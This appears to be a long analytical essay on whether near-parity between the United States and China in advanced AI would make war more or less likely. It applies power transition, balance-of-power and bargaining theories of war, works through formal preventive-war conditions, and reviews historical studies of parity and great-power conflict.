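The last row comes from an article in E-International Relations that objects to the common treatment of power transition theory as a branch of realism, the school to which Morgenthau and Waltz belonged.

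These differences affect what a government should do. If Organski was right, the United States could live safely beside an equally strong China that was content with the existing rules, so it would make sense to offer China a larger role in the IMF. If Waltz was right, even a contented China would have to prepare for the day when American policy changed, and a larger role in the IMF would not change that. A finding that equal states rarely fight would not show which of them was right, because the states that stayed at peace might be the ones that were content with the rules.

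Superintelligence could make the first row of the table obsolete. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that used it to gain a decisive advantage could turn anarchy into hierarchy. Unlike Organski's dominant state, such a state might not need the cooperation of other great powers. Waltz advises states to build up arms or find allies, but by then the others could no longer do either effectively.

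### Balancing in an AI race

If two countries reach the same level of AI at about the same time, neither can use it to dominate the other. Both have similar systems for writing cyberattacks and defending against them, and for designing weapons and countermeasures. Each is fairly safe as long as the other is not ahead.

External balancing can do almost nothing to close the gap in computing power. By Segal's figures, countries other than the United States and China had only about 10% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Even if they had lent all of it to China, the coalition would have had only a third as much as the United States. Allies could help in other ways, such as supplying chips or refusing to sell them to a rival.

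China therefore has to rely on internal balancing, which in AI includes copying. Engineers read published research and study rival products, and spies can steal what companies do not publish. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A state that steals them gets a finished system without paying to develop it. Soviet spies obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

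American officials see such theft as a threat. A balance-of-power theorist could see it as stabilising, because a state that can copy its rival's models has less need to attack it. But two countries with the same model can still have unequal computing power. If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it could run far fewer copies than the United States could. Once those copies are doing the research, the country that can run more of them should pull ahead again, and the other would have to keep stealing models to catch up.

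### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The title refers to proposals for a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would be decisive, and work out what else follows from that premise.

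Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on two premises. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments know this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, China would have to see an American programme as a threat to its existence, because success would leave it unable to deter an American attack. It would therefore have to act before the programme succeeded. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. An all-out war would be as bad for China as losing the race, but its leaders might hope that a limited attack would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive.

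They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players didn't risk the destruction of their own cities.

Secrecy does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China keeps pace and the United States gains little by racing. If American security stops them, China loses its peaceful way of catching up and has more reason to attack. Concentrating the work at a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy.

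Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a programme that needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity is hard to hide. Or China might think its chance of winning the race was good enough that an attack was not worth the risk.

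The last of these is a near-tie, so in this argument near-equality does help to prevent war. An equal rival holds back because it thinks it might win the race, rather than because it doubts that it would win a war, as in the standard theory. One bad intelligence report could end that hope. A near-tie also leaves neither side time to make its systems safe, which Katzke and Futerman consider a serious danger in its own right. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Even if the builders kept control, a few people would hold enough power to overthrow their own government.

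They argue that both countries would prefer that neither raced, because racing is so dangerous. They illustrate this with a simple game. If both states hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore race only if it expects its rival to race, which makes the game a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

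Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The two choices are then worth:

holding back = 10*p*

racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these numbers, a government needs very little trust in its rival, and inspections might be good enough even if they often missed cheating.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. A government that expected to avoid war, keep control of its superintelligence and dominate the world afterwards might value that outcome at 9. It would then hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not help. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States chooses to build because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence,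 but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not.

A later paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), extends this approach by making the balance between the two states part of the game. It represents this balance as a number that is 0 at perfect parity and rises without limit as one state pulls ahead.

*The Manhattan Trap* depends mostly on the premise that AI could give one state a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can copy it and keep up, much as they did with the technologies of the industrial revolution. No state would then gain a decisive advantage, and there would be much less reason to attack. Their argument therefore holds only if progress is too fast for the follower to catch up, but visible enough for it to see the danger in time to strike. Both could be true, since a government can spot a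 data centre years before it knows what the machines inside will produce, but if it attacked that early, it would be starting a war based on a forecast.

The premise about awareness is also uncertain. CNAS found that AGI was not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community. If Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence to be decisive, they have little reason to risk war over it, though their expectations could change quickly.

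Katzke and Futerman also assume that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, which would make a ban easier to check. This seems less likely now than it did in 2024. The companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to the public, and they use some of the same models for both. A rival government would find it hard to distinguish their commercial work from an attempt to build superintelligence.

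Some writers propose that rivals adopt a policy of openly threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* counts this as an alternative to racing because it would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation.

### Does a balance have time to form?

The most serious objection to relying on a balance in AI is that balances form slowly. Waltz was confident that a new one would follow the Cold War but said the theory could not predict when. He thought it would seem to emerge slowly to people at the time but suddenly to later historians. A takeoff might be over in a year or two. If one country gained a decisive advantage in that time, its rivals would not have the second chance to build up their strength that Napoleon's enemies had. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that rivals who feared this might take military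 action to prevent it. The lack of time for peaceful balancing would then be a cause of war.

Supporters of the theory can reply that a near-tie leaves a country with less adjusting to do, because a country one month behind mostly has to continue its existing work, while one ten years behind has to build an industry. This is a good reply, but it requires a closer race than the present one. Today's gap of about eight months does not let the United States dominate China. If progress became ten times as fast, a lag of just under one month would represent as much progress as eight months does today. To be as safe during such a takeoff as it is now, China would have to cut its lag by about nine-tenths, with much less computing power. Even that may not be enough if the same amount of progress matters more once AI is better than any human expert.

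*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a tie in an AGI race may lack the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear rivals cautious. In a nuclear standoff, both sides fear retaliation, so a state that waits can expect to survive. The more damage retaliation would do, the more a state would need to gain before it struck first. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the first state to succeed dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting does not make the world any safer, because a rival may deploy a dangerous system anyway, so the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on when a state deploys its AI. The model covers rushing to deploy AI, not starting a war, and it assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. If the runner-up could still defend itself, being equal would give both sides a reason to slow down.

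Governments might also try to create a balance by agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with secure hardware that could check or enforce agreed rules. States could use them to guarantee that AI development would not significantly change the balance of power between them. A weaker version would let the balance shift but guarantee that no state's AI would undermine another's sovereignty, especially its nuclear deterrent. The state with the lead in AI could also install its best model on secure devices in the rival's country, giving the rival private access that the leading state could not revoke. Alternatively, both could agree that neither would start a large training run without the other's approval.

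*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what a leading state could do without equalising AI power. Its options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behaviour, and using hardware to block certain capabilities in those models. Waltz would probably have doubted that such assurances were enough, since a government that can write a rule into a model can usually remove it. Sharing access would be harder to reverse, but the leader would have to give up part of its advantage, and it would be more likely to agree while that advantage was still small.

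## The view that expected change matters more than the present balance

Power transition theorists and balance-of-power theorists both ask when a state could expect to gain by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought this left out the real puzzle. Both sides lose lives and money in a war whoever wins, so they would always do better to agree on the outcome beforehand, and an explanation of war has to show why they didn't.

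In the earlier example, two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting over it. If their chances are even, each can expect 30 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. If one has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 60 and its rival can expect nothing, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger country between 60 and 100. The range of acceptable deals moves in the stronger country's favour, but it is 40 wide in both cases, which is the sum of the two countries' costs. A deal that both prefer to war is available at any balance of power, although the stronger country can expect better terms.

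Fearon found two convincing reasons why sensible governments might still fail to reach a peaceful settlement. A state may have private information about its strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff. Or the states may face a commitment problem, because one that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future power.

Fearon was less convinced by the idea that some prizes are impossible to divide, because governments can pay each other or trade one issue for another, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, rejected the idea altogether. Two states that want the same indivisible island could draw lots for it, with the same odds they would have in a war, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the loser could refuse to hand the island over, which is again a commitment problem. The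 same may be true of superintelligence, since only one country can build it first, but the two could share the benefits if each believed the other's promise to do so.

### Matching benefits to power

Powell's earlier model, from 1996, shows how the risk of war depends on the division of benefits as well as the division of power. In the model, one state is content with its share of the benefits and the other may not be. The contented state does not know how costly its rival would find a war, so it does not know how much to offer to prevent one. A larger offer reduces the risk of war but leaves the contented state with less if the rival accepts.

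Suppose a challenger has half of the power but only a quarter of the benefits. If the contented state's losses from fighting would equal 80% of the total benefits, it offers to raise the challenger's share to 40% and accepts a 10% risk of war. If its losses would equal less than half of the total, it offers no increase and accepts a 25% risk. Averaged over all the losses it might face, the probability of war is about 19%.

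In general, if *g* is the gap between a state's share of power and its share of benefits, then for gaps of up to one half:

probability of war = *g* − *g*²

The probability stays at 25% for larger gaps. The table gives results for two states, A and B, that divide all the power and benefits between them.

| A's share of power | A has 25% of the benefits | A has 50% of the benefits | A has 75% of the benefits |
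|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 19% | 25% |
| 50% | 19% | 0% | 19% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | 0% |

The middle row shows parity, which is perfectly safe if the two states share the benefits equally and fairly dangerous if they do not. A state with three-quarters of the power is no threat if it already has three-quarters of the benefits, but it is a serious threat if it has only one quarter. Both older schools are therefore right only in special cases. The 19% and 25% depend on Powell's assumption that a state's losses from war are equally likely to be anything from nothing to the value of the whole prize. The zeros hold for any pattern of losses, as long as governments do not like taking risks.

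This is close to Gilpin's idea of disequilibrium, as Powell noted, and to the later model by Herrera and colleagues. It may help explain why statistical studies of parity have conflicting results, since most of them measured power but not how benefits were divided between states.

Equally good AI would therefore not by itself make the United States and China safe from each other. If China's power outgrew its share of the benefits, the United States could reduce the risk of war by making concessions. In this model, power never changes, so a concession that satisfies the challenger today will satisfy it for good, but real governments have to worry about what their rival will ask for next.

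### Promises that a stronger state would break

In the 1996 model, war happens only because the contented state is unsure how much it must offer. If it knew, it would always offer enough. Powell later thought this fitted some wars badly. In the 1930s Britain and France made a series of concessions to Hitler, partly because they did not know what he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became surer of what he wanted and less willing to give it to him, so better information brought war closer. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength, yet the war continues.

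A commitment problem can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other. Suppose one state is rising and the other is declining. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it offers to treat its rival generously later. The declining state would prefer a generous peace to war, but once the rising state has grown, it can demand new terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. Both states know that the guarantee will then be worthless, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, so the declining state may fight now.

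On Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not believe that its rival will ever attack it. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, for example, the worry was that a country controlling so much of the world's oil could dictate terms to those who needed it, though nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States.

The declining state does not have to think badly of its rival's motives either. Before 1914, Austria-Hungary and Germany watched Russia's army grow and feared what this would mean for the Balkans, where Russian support for Slav nationalists threatened to break up the Austrian empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but Fearon argues that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. A stronger Russia could have gained more in the Balkans, and any Russian government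 would have been tempted to try.

Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

### The condition for preventive war

Formally, let everything the two states will divide, now and in the future, be worth 1. The declining state's chance of winning a war is *p* today and *p′* after power has shifted. The weight on the future, *d*, is the share of the total value that comes after the shift, so 1 − *d* comes before it. If there is a war, the declining state loses *a* and the rising state loses *b* from the fighting itself, each measured as a share of what is still to be divided when the war starts.

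If the declining state fights today, it can expect *p* − *a*. If it waits, the best its rival can do for it at first is to let it have everything until the shift, which is worth 1 − *d*. After the shift, the rising state could get 1 − *p′* − *b* by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state with at most *p′* + *b* of what remains. It will therefore attack if:

*p* − *a* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p′* + *b*)

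Rearranging gives:

*d*(*p* − *p′*) > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) + *a* + *d*·*b*

The left-hand side is the declining state's loss of power, weighted by how much of the future it affects. The right-hand side contains the extra benefits the rising state can give the declining state before the shift, and then the two states' costs of war. This is Powell's general condition from 2006, with the whole stake scaled to 1. In Powell's terms, the rising state's gain in what it can secure by force must exceed the surplus the two states would save by not fighting.

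Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the two states are equal today, so *p* is 0.5. If the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.36. The extra benefits its rival can offer before the shift are worth 0.05. War follows if *a* + 0.9*b* is below 0.31. The declining state therefore attacks if war would cost each state 15% of the stake, but not if it would cost each 20%.

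Now suppose the declining state expects its chance to fall only to 0.45. The left-hand side is then 0.045, less than the 0.05 the rising state can offer. War never follows, even if fighting does no damage, because the rising state can offer enough in the meantime to make up for such a small loss.

If *d* is 0.99 instead, the same small loss can lead to war. The left-hand side is 0.0495 and the rival can offer only 0.005 before the shift, so war follows if *a* + 0.99*b* is below 0.0445.

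Faster change raises *d*, because the rising state has less time beforehand to compensate its rival and more of the total value comes afterwards. A government that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's has a *d* of 0.9 if the shift takes a year and about 0.99 if it takes five weeks. A five-point loss of power could therefore never justify a war if it took a year, but might if it took five weeks. Even then, each side would have to lose little more than 2% of everything at stake by fighting, and the losses in a war between the United States and China would surely be greater.

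In the limit, where the shift is almost instantaneous, the condition becomes very simple. War requires a shift in power larger than the two states' combined costs:

*p* − *p′* > *a* + *b*

Powell measures the cost as the fraction of the stake that a war destroys, whoever wins. If a war would destroy 20% of the stake, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points, and if it would destroy 40%, by more than 67 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, so the argument depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons still deter. For very large shifts, speed matters less than size. When the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1, increasing *d* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the cost threshold only from 0.31 to 0.39.

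These calculations assume that the declining state gets the best peace terms its rival would accept. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the offers and keeps everything that peace saves, so the declining state can expect only *p′* − *a* in the future. Its cost of fighting hardly affects the decision, because it lowers the value of a future peace almost as much as that of a war today. With *d* at 0.99 and a loss of only five points, the declining state would then fight unless the war cost it nearly half of the stake. A rising power that looks likely to drive a hard bargain is therefore much more likely to be attacked than one with a reputation for compromise.

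### Slow decline and steep decline

Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts in national power can cause preventive war too, if they persist. Most shifts take decades, so this kind of war may be less rare than it would be if only fast shifts could cause it.

A simple case shows why expected change can matter more than the present balance. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is 50% today and falls by three points a year for ten years, to 20%. It values each year's benefits at 98% of the year before's, and a war would cost each side 5% of the stake. If the state looks only one year ahead, it has no reason to fight, because war would be worthwhile only if it cost the two sides less than about 2% of the stake between them. If it looks ten years ahead, that threshold rises to about 15%. The actual cost, weighted in the same way, is about 9%, so the state attacks now, even though its chance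 of winning will fall only slightly this year and next.

Krainin also found that a shift in power may lead to war only after a delay. While most of the decline is still far off, the rising state has plenty of time to compensate its rival, but it can offer less as the decline gets closer. This links the bargaining theory to Organski's slow transitions and means that years of peace during a power shift are not good evidence that the danger has passed.

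A state can have a motive for preventive war without being overtaken. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can weaken the stronger state's bargaining position enough to provoke a limited strike. He also points out that a government with a preventive motive may not want to fire first. In 1914 German leaders wanted to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would get the blame.

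In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant military power that expects a steep and unavoidable decline. The danger is greatest if it is ahead in weapons but behind in economic strength and population, because it then has little hope of recovering later. Such a state needs a large military advantage when there are several great powers, since the others may join forces against it. With two great powers, it has only one rival to beat, so it may attack even if they are about equal.

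Copeland argues that having only two great powers removes a restraint on a declining state, whereas Waltz thought it made the world safer. The United States has the stronger armed forces, while China has many more people and a larger manufacturing base, so Copeland's description of a leading state worried about decline has usually seemed to fit America. But if AI came to matter more than population and American AI kept improving faster than China's, China would be the country facing decline.

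Theories of this kind are difficult to test because governments act on what they expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that statistical tests require a measure of leaders' expectations about future power, not just a record of how much power each state actually had.

### What this implies for a near-tie

Fearon, Powell and Copeland were not writing about AI, so applying their arguments to a near-tie in AI means extrapolating. Suppose the United States and China would have equal chances in a war today, and each is equally likely to pull ahead in AI. The one that does will have a 90% chance of winning a war, and the other will have 10%. On average, each country can then expect the same 50% chance it has now, so the expected shift in power is zero and neither has a preventive reason to start a war. Fighting today would offer even odds but destroy part of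 what the winner would gain, whereas the race offers the same odds without the destruction, provided neither country loses control of its AI. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, a rival that thinks its chances in the race are good enough holds back for the same reason.

The motive to attack appears once one country is visibly ahead, because its rival then expects a 10% chance instead of 50%. With *d* at 0.9, the rival would attack if the weighted cost of war were below 0.31, as in the first example.

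The rival has a reason to attack only if it sees the lead before the leader can use it. An attack would come too late to prevent anything if AI turned into military power before anyone noticed. If a lead became obvious a year before it had any military effect, the danger of an attack would last for that year, but the two governments could also use the time to negotiate.

Both governments can also be wrong about the future balance. Suppose each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will pull ahead. They cannot both be right, but each now expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 50% to 34%. With *d* at 0.9, each would have a reason to attack if the weighted cost of war were below about 0.09. Two pessimistic governments could therefore be in more danger of war than two that were too confident of winning the AI race, although overconfidence about winning a war would increase the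 danger.

The United States is ahead in both AI models and computing power, so China has some reason to expect to fall further behind. Whether this gives China a motive for war depends on how much military power an AI lead would bring. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could make governments fear a shift in the balance of power, and that states have gone to war over such fears before. But they doubt that AI would lead to war this way, because leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief would reduce the risk of preventive war, but only until leaders began to take the technology seriously. It might also lead them to take the danger of uncontrolled AI too lightly.

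The leading country could try to solve the commitment problem by making its promises easier to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that this would be hard if China were very confident that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to abuse it. If China were unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, partial assurances might be enough to keep it from attacking.

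A promise from the leading country can prevent a war even if the country that is behind thinks the promise will probably be broken. Suppose a war would cost each side 10% of the stake, *d* is 0.9, and the country that is behind expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 10%. Without a promise, it attacks. If the leader promises to treat it as an equal whatever happens, and it thinks there is a better than one-in-three chance that the promise will hold, it no longer has a reason to attack.

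### When even a balanced race is dangerous

Equal prospects would offer little protection if striking first brought a large advantage. Powell showed that such an advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike and so becomes weaker. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this situation as strategically equivalent to the usual case for preventive war. If each country would have a 60% chance of winning by attacking first and a 40% chance if attacked, then on Powell's condition war follows if fighting would destroy less than a sixth of the stake. AI might create such an advantage if, for example, a surprise cyberattack could disable a rival's data centres and air defences together.

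Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In 1914 European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought such advantages were more likely to shrink the range of deals both sides would accept, which raised the risk that a bluff or a misjudgement would lead to war.

Powell also described how war could follow from the cost of keeping up. In the earlier example, two equal countries divide a prize of 100, so each has 50 in peace and could expect 30 from war. If each has to spend 25 on weapons to stay level with the other, it has only 25 left to enjoy in peace. War becomes the better choice because the winner would no longer have to arm against anyone. Both countries would be better off if they agreed to spend less, but neither can be sure that the other would keep to the agreement. A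 near-tie in AI could become dangerous in this way if it lasted for years and both governments spent heavily on data centres just to avoid falling behind, even if neither ever expected to lose.

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker, which may make war look less likely than it is. In Powell's example, a ruling group is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles, so it may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what a peaceful country would have. Its domestic opponents could avoid war by promising to look after the group once it had lost office, but they cannot commit to keeping that promise either.

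A more basic objection is that the theory explains why a war starts but not how fighting solves the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev criticise all the standard versions for this, since they usually assume that one side wins everything and the game ends. A strike on AI data centres would not end the rivalry, because the country that lost them would recover, as defeated powers do in what Organski and Kugler call the phoenix factor. The attacker would then face the same fear again, having also made an enemy.

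A declining state can also try to slow its rival's rise without going to war. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, cite a model by Schram in which low-level conflict can solve the commitment problem by making the shift in power too slow to be worth a war. Sabotaging a rival's AI projects, such as its training runs, might do the same, provided the rival did not retaliate with something worse.

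### Bargaining over chips

Advanced chips are both valuable in themselves and a source of future power. A country that gives some up in a bargain today will be in a weaker position for the next one. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this problem using territory. In each round, one state demands a new division of the land, and the other accepts or fights. The more land a state held in the previous round, the better its chance of winning a war.

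Fearon found that a threatened state will give up land rather than fight, even though every concession makes the next demand harder to resist, as long as each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The state making the demands asks each time for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between giving way and fighting, a pattern Fearon calls "salami tactics". If extra land adds little to a state's military power, the concessions stop at a rough balance. If it adds a lot, the side that began with less gradually loses nearly everything without a war.

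War becomes possible when a single concession greatly strengthens the other side, for example by giving it control of a mountain pass. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union attacked. In Fearon's model, even a small jump in military power can lead to war if governments care enough about the future. Powell showed that this result depends on treating the damage from war as tiny compared with the value of the whole future. If a war would destroy 20% of the stake, the concession has to improve the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points for war to become possible.

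On Fearon's reasoning, the United States and China should find it easier to bargain over chip export licences than over Taiwan, because chip sales can shift power gradually. If the United States allowed China to buy a few thousand more chips each month, each shipment would change the balance very little, and the United States could stop if China began to demand too much. But if a certain amount of computing power were enough to start a self-reinforcing takeoff in AI progress, the shipment that took China past that threshold would matter far more than all the earlier ones. Control of Taiwan's chip factories would shift the balance even more, because no government could hand them over a few at a time.

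A takeoff could also resemble the case in which extra land adds a lot to military power, since more chips would mean more automated researchers. A country that started slightly behind might then concede one issue after another until it lost its independence. It would never have a good moment to fight, so peace would last, but on terms its government would have been desperate to avoid at the start.

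Fearon's work also suggests why the country leading in AI might share chips. A rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength so that its rivals do not attack it. European powers did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries through a practice they called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too.

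Liu and Wen themselves write about trade, where they see a different use for restrictions. In their model, a rising state deliberately keeps some trade barriers in place to limit the size of the shared market, so that a declining rival has less to gain by fighting for control of it. They apply this to the United States and China. High trade barriers kept the Chinese market from being worth a fight until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. After the barriers came down, China's share of economic power kept growing, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. The example fits the theory only loosely, since tariffs are not an attack and a president may impose them for many reasons. But it suggests that economic barriers can sometimes reduce the motive for a preventive attack.

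American chip controls may reduce that motive for the United States because they slow China's rise. But if China fears that an American takeoff will leave it helpless, the controls make the shift it fears larger and faster, and leave the United States with less time and fewer ways to compensate China.

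## What past wars show about parity

The three views make different predictions about when great powers fight, and political scientists have tested them against the historical record for half a century. The best-known test is in *The War Ledger*, where Organski and Kugler examined relations among the strongest countries from 1860 to 1975.

### Twenty cases

Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product. They divided the period into stretches of about twenty years and paired the leading powers in each. Each case in their table is one pair in one stretch, such as Britain and Germany in the years around 1914. They counted only major wars, meaning those with great powers on both sides and exceptionally heavy losses. Kugler and Organski reprinted the results in 1989.

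| Power of the two states | Cases | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly stronger | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

When two states were equal in power and neither was overtaking the other, they were as peaceful as pairs in which one was much stronger. Every war occurred when one state was overtaking the other, though half of the overtaking cases stayed peaceful. The table therefore supports the strict form of power transition theory, but not the looser claim that equality is dangerous in itself. It fits about equally well with the view that expected change matters most.

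Twenty cases cannot show very much. If the five wars were scattered among them at random, the chance that all five would fall in the bottom row is about 1 in 62, which is fairly good evidence that overtaking matters. But there is a 28% chance that none would fall among the four cases of preponderance, so the table is hardly evidence that preponderance keeps the peace.

Even the result for overtaking is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the five cases can include the same world war more than once. Britain and Germany count as one pair, for example, and Russia and Germany as another. If the five cases amount to three independent wars, the chance that all three would fall in the bottom row by luck rises to about one in ten.

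### Later tests on great powers

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had "very serious objections" to how Organski and Kugler ran their test. They included all the great powers, not just the few strongest, and replaced national product with a broader measure of power. Their results differed considerably from the originals, but they still found that transitions tended to come before wars. This supports the theory's link between transitions and war but weakens its explanation for that link. If overtaking is dangerous between any two great powers, the cause is probably not a contest over who runs the international system, since the third and fourth strongest states are not competing for that.

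Woosang Kim (1992) extended the test back to 1648–1815 and counted the help each side could expect from its allies as well as its own strength. Kim again found a link between power transitions and great-power war. Organski had explained transitions by industrialisation, which had barely begun by 1815, so his explanation cannot account for these earlier wars.

In another paper from the same year, Kim and James Morrow argued that the moment of equality has no special importance. If both governments can see a shift in power coming, the rising state should win concessions as it grows, whether it is on its way to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength. Its grievances therefore need not build up until it draws level. In their model, war depends more on how much damage the two sides expect from it and on how each judges the changing risks.

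Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, studied a period in which six wars had great powers on opposite sides, from the Crimean War to the Second World War. Moul found that European great powers within reach of each other fought as they approached parity. For example, on Moul's figures, Prussia had 65% of Austria's capabilities in 1860 and 95% in 1865, and the two went to war in 1866. But Prussia had also reached 95% in 1861, and in 1864 they fought side by side against Denmark.

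Moul's figures required some guesswork. To compare the two sides in the Crimean War, Moul had to estimate how much strength Britain and France lost by shipping their armies from Portsmouth and Marseilles. Moul calls the resulting ratio arbitrary but reasonable. With only six wars to explain, a few such choices could change the result.

### Do disputes between equals become wars?

Wars are so rare that many researchers study militarised disputes instead, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. A dispute can be as small as a border skirmish. Researchers can then compare how often disputes between equally powerful states and disputes between unequal ones turn into wars.

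In a second article, from 1988, Moul found that serious disputes among the European great powers were more likely to become wars when the two sides were equals. Daniel Geller studied 456 disputes between long-standing rivals, not all of them great powers, and found that parity, or a shift towards it, was about twice as likely to be associated with war as preponderance was. If the risk is low to begin with, doubling it still leaves it fairly low. For example, if one dispute in twenty led to war under preponderance, one in ten would do so at parity.

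Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss (1984) studied international conflicts from 1815 to 1965, including those of small states, and found instead that conflicts between equals were less likely to escalate. They also paid close attention to allies. A small country with a powerful ally may be as safe as a strong country, so a study that leaves out the ally will classify a fairly even contest as lopsided.

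All these studies cover only disputes that started, so they leave out any that equality prevented. Suppose a hundred pairs of equal states have 10 disputes, of which 2 become wars, and a hundred unequal pairs have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. A dispute between equals is then twice as likely to end in war, as in Geller's data, but the equal pairs have half as many wars. Equal states may quarrel only over the things they care about most.

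Stuart Bremer (1992) avoided this problem by looking at every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and asking which pairs went to war with each other. He compared seven conditions. Being neighbours mattered most, followed by having no alliance, lacking advanced economies and lacking democratic governments. The fifth condition was that neither state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. It did make war more likely, which gives some support to the view that parity is dangerous.

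Erich Weede found in 1976 that overwhelming preponderance kept the peace between neighbouring countries in Asia, but by "overwhelming" he meant an advantage of about 10:1. The United States has nothing like that advantage over China in national power, and few of those who want a clear American lead in AI expect one. We can infer little about what would happen if the ratio went from 5:4 to 2:1 from evidence that a country rarely fights another with a tenth of its strength.

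Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used an even larger dataset, with more than 571,000 observations of pairs of countries between 1821 and 2001. Most pairs have nothing to fight about (Fogg's example is Nicaragua and Madagascar), so Fogg scored each pair by how much the two countries mattered to each other, based on their power and the distance between them. War was more likely when the balance of power between two countries changed quickly, and the state that wanted to change the existing order was often not the one that started the war.

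The finding about speed is especially relevant to an AI takeoff, but it comes from one student thesis and is based on yearly changes in national power, not in AI. Although there are many observations, the results depend on a fairly small number of wars, because each pair of countries is counted again every year and in almost all of those years the pair was at peace.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison's list is better known than any of these studies. It covers about five hundred years and contains sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Spain's rise past Portugal, America's rise past Britain, the Cold War, and the growth of German influence in Europe since reunification.

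Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object mainly to how Allison chose his cases. Historians write more about rivalries that led to great wars than about those that faded away, so a search of history books will tend to miss the peaceful cases. Adding just eight peaceful cases would lower the rate of war from 75% to 50%.

Some of the wars on the list also have little to do with near-equality. Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's when it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Allison's rivalries often lasted for decades, so there were many years in which war could start. If a rivalry lasts fifty years and has a 75% chance of ending in war, the chance of war in any single year is under 3%.

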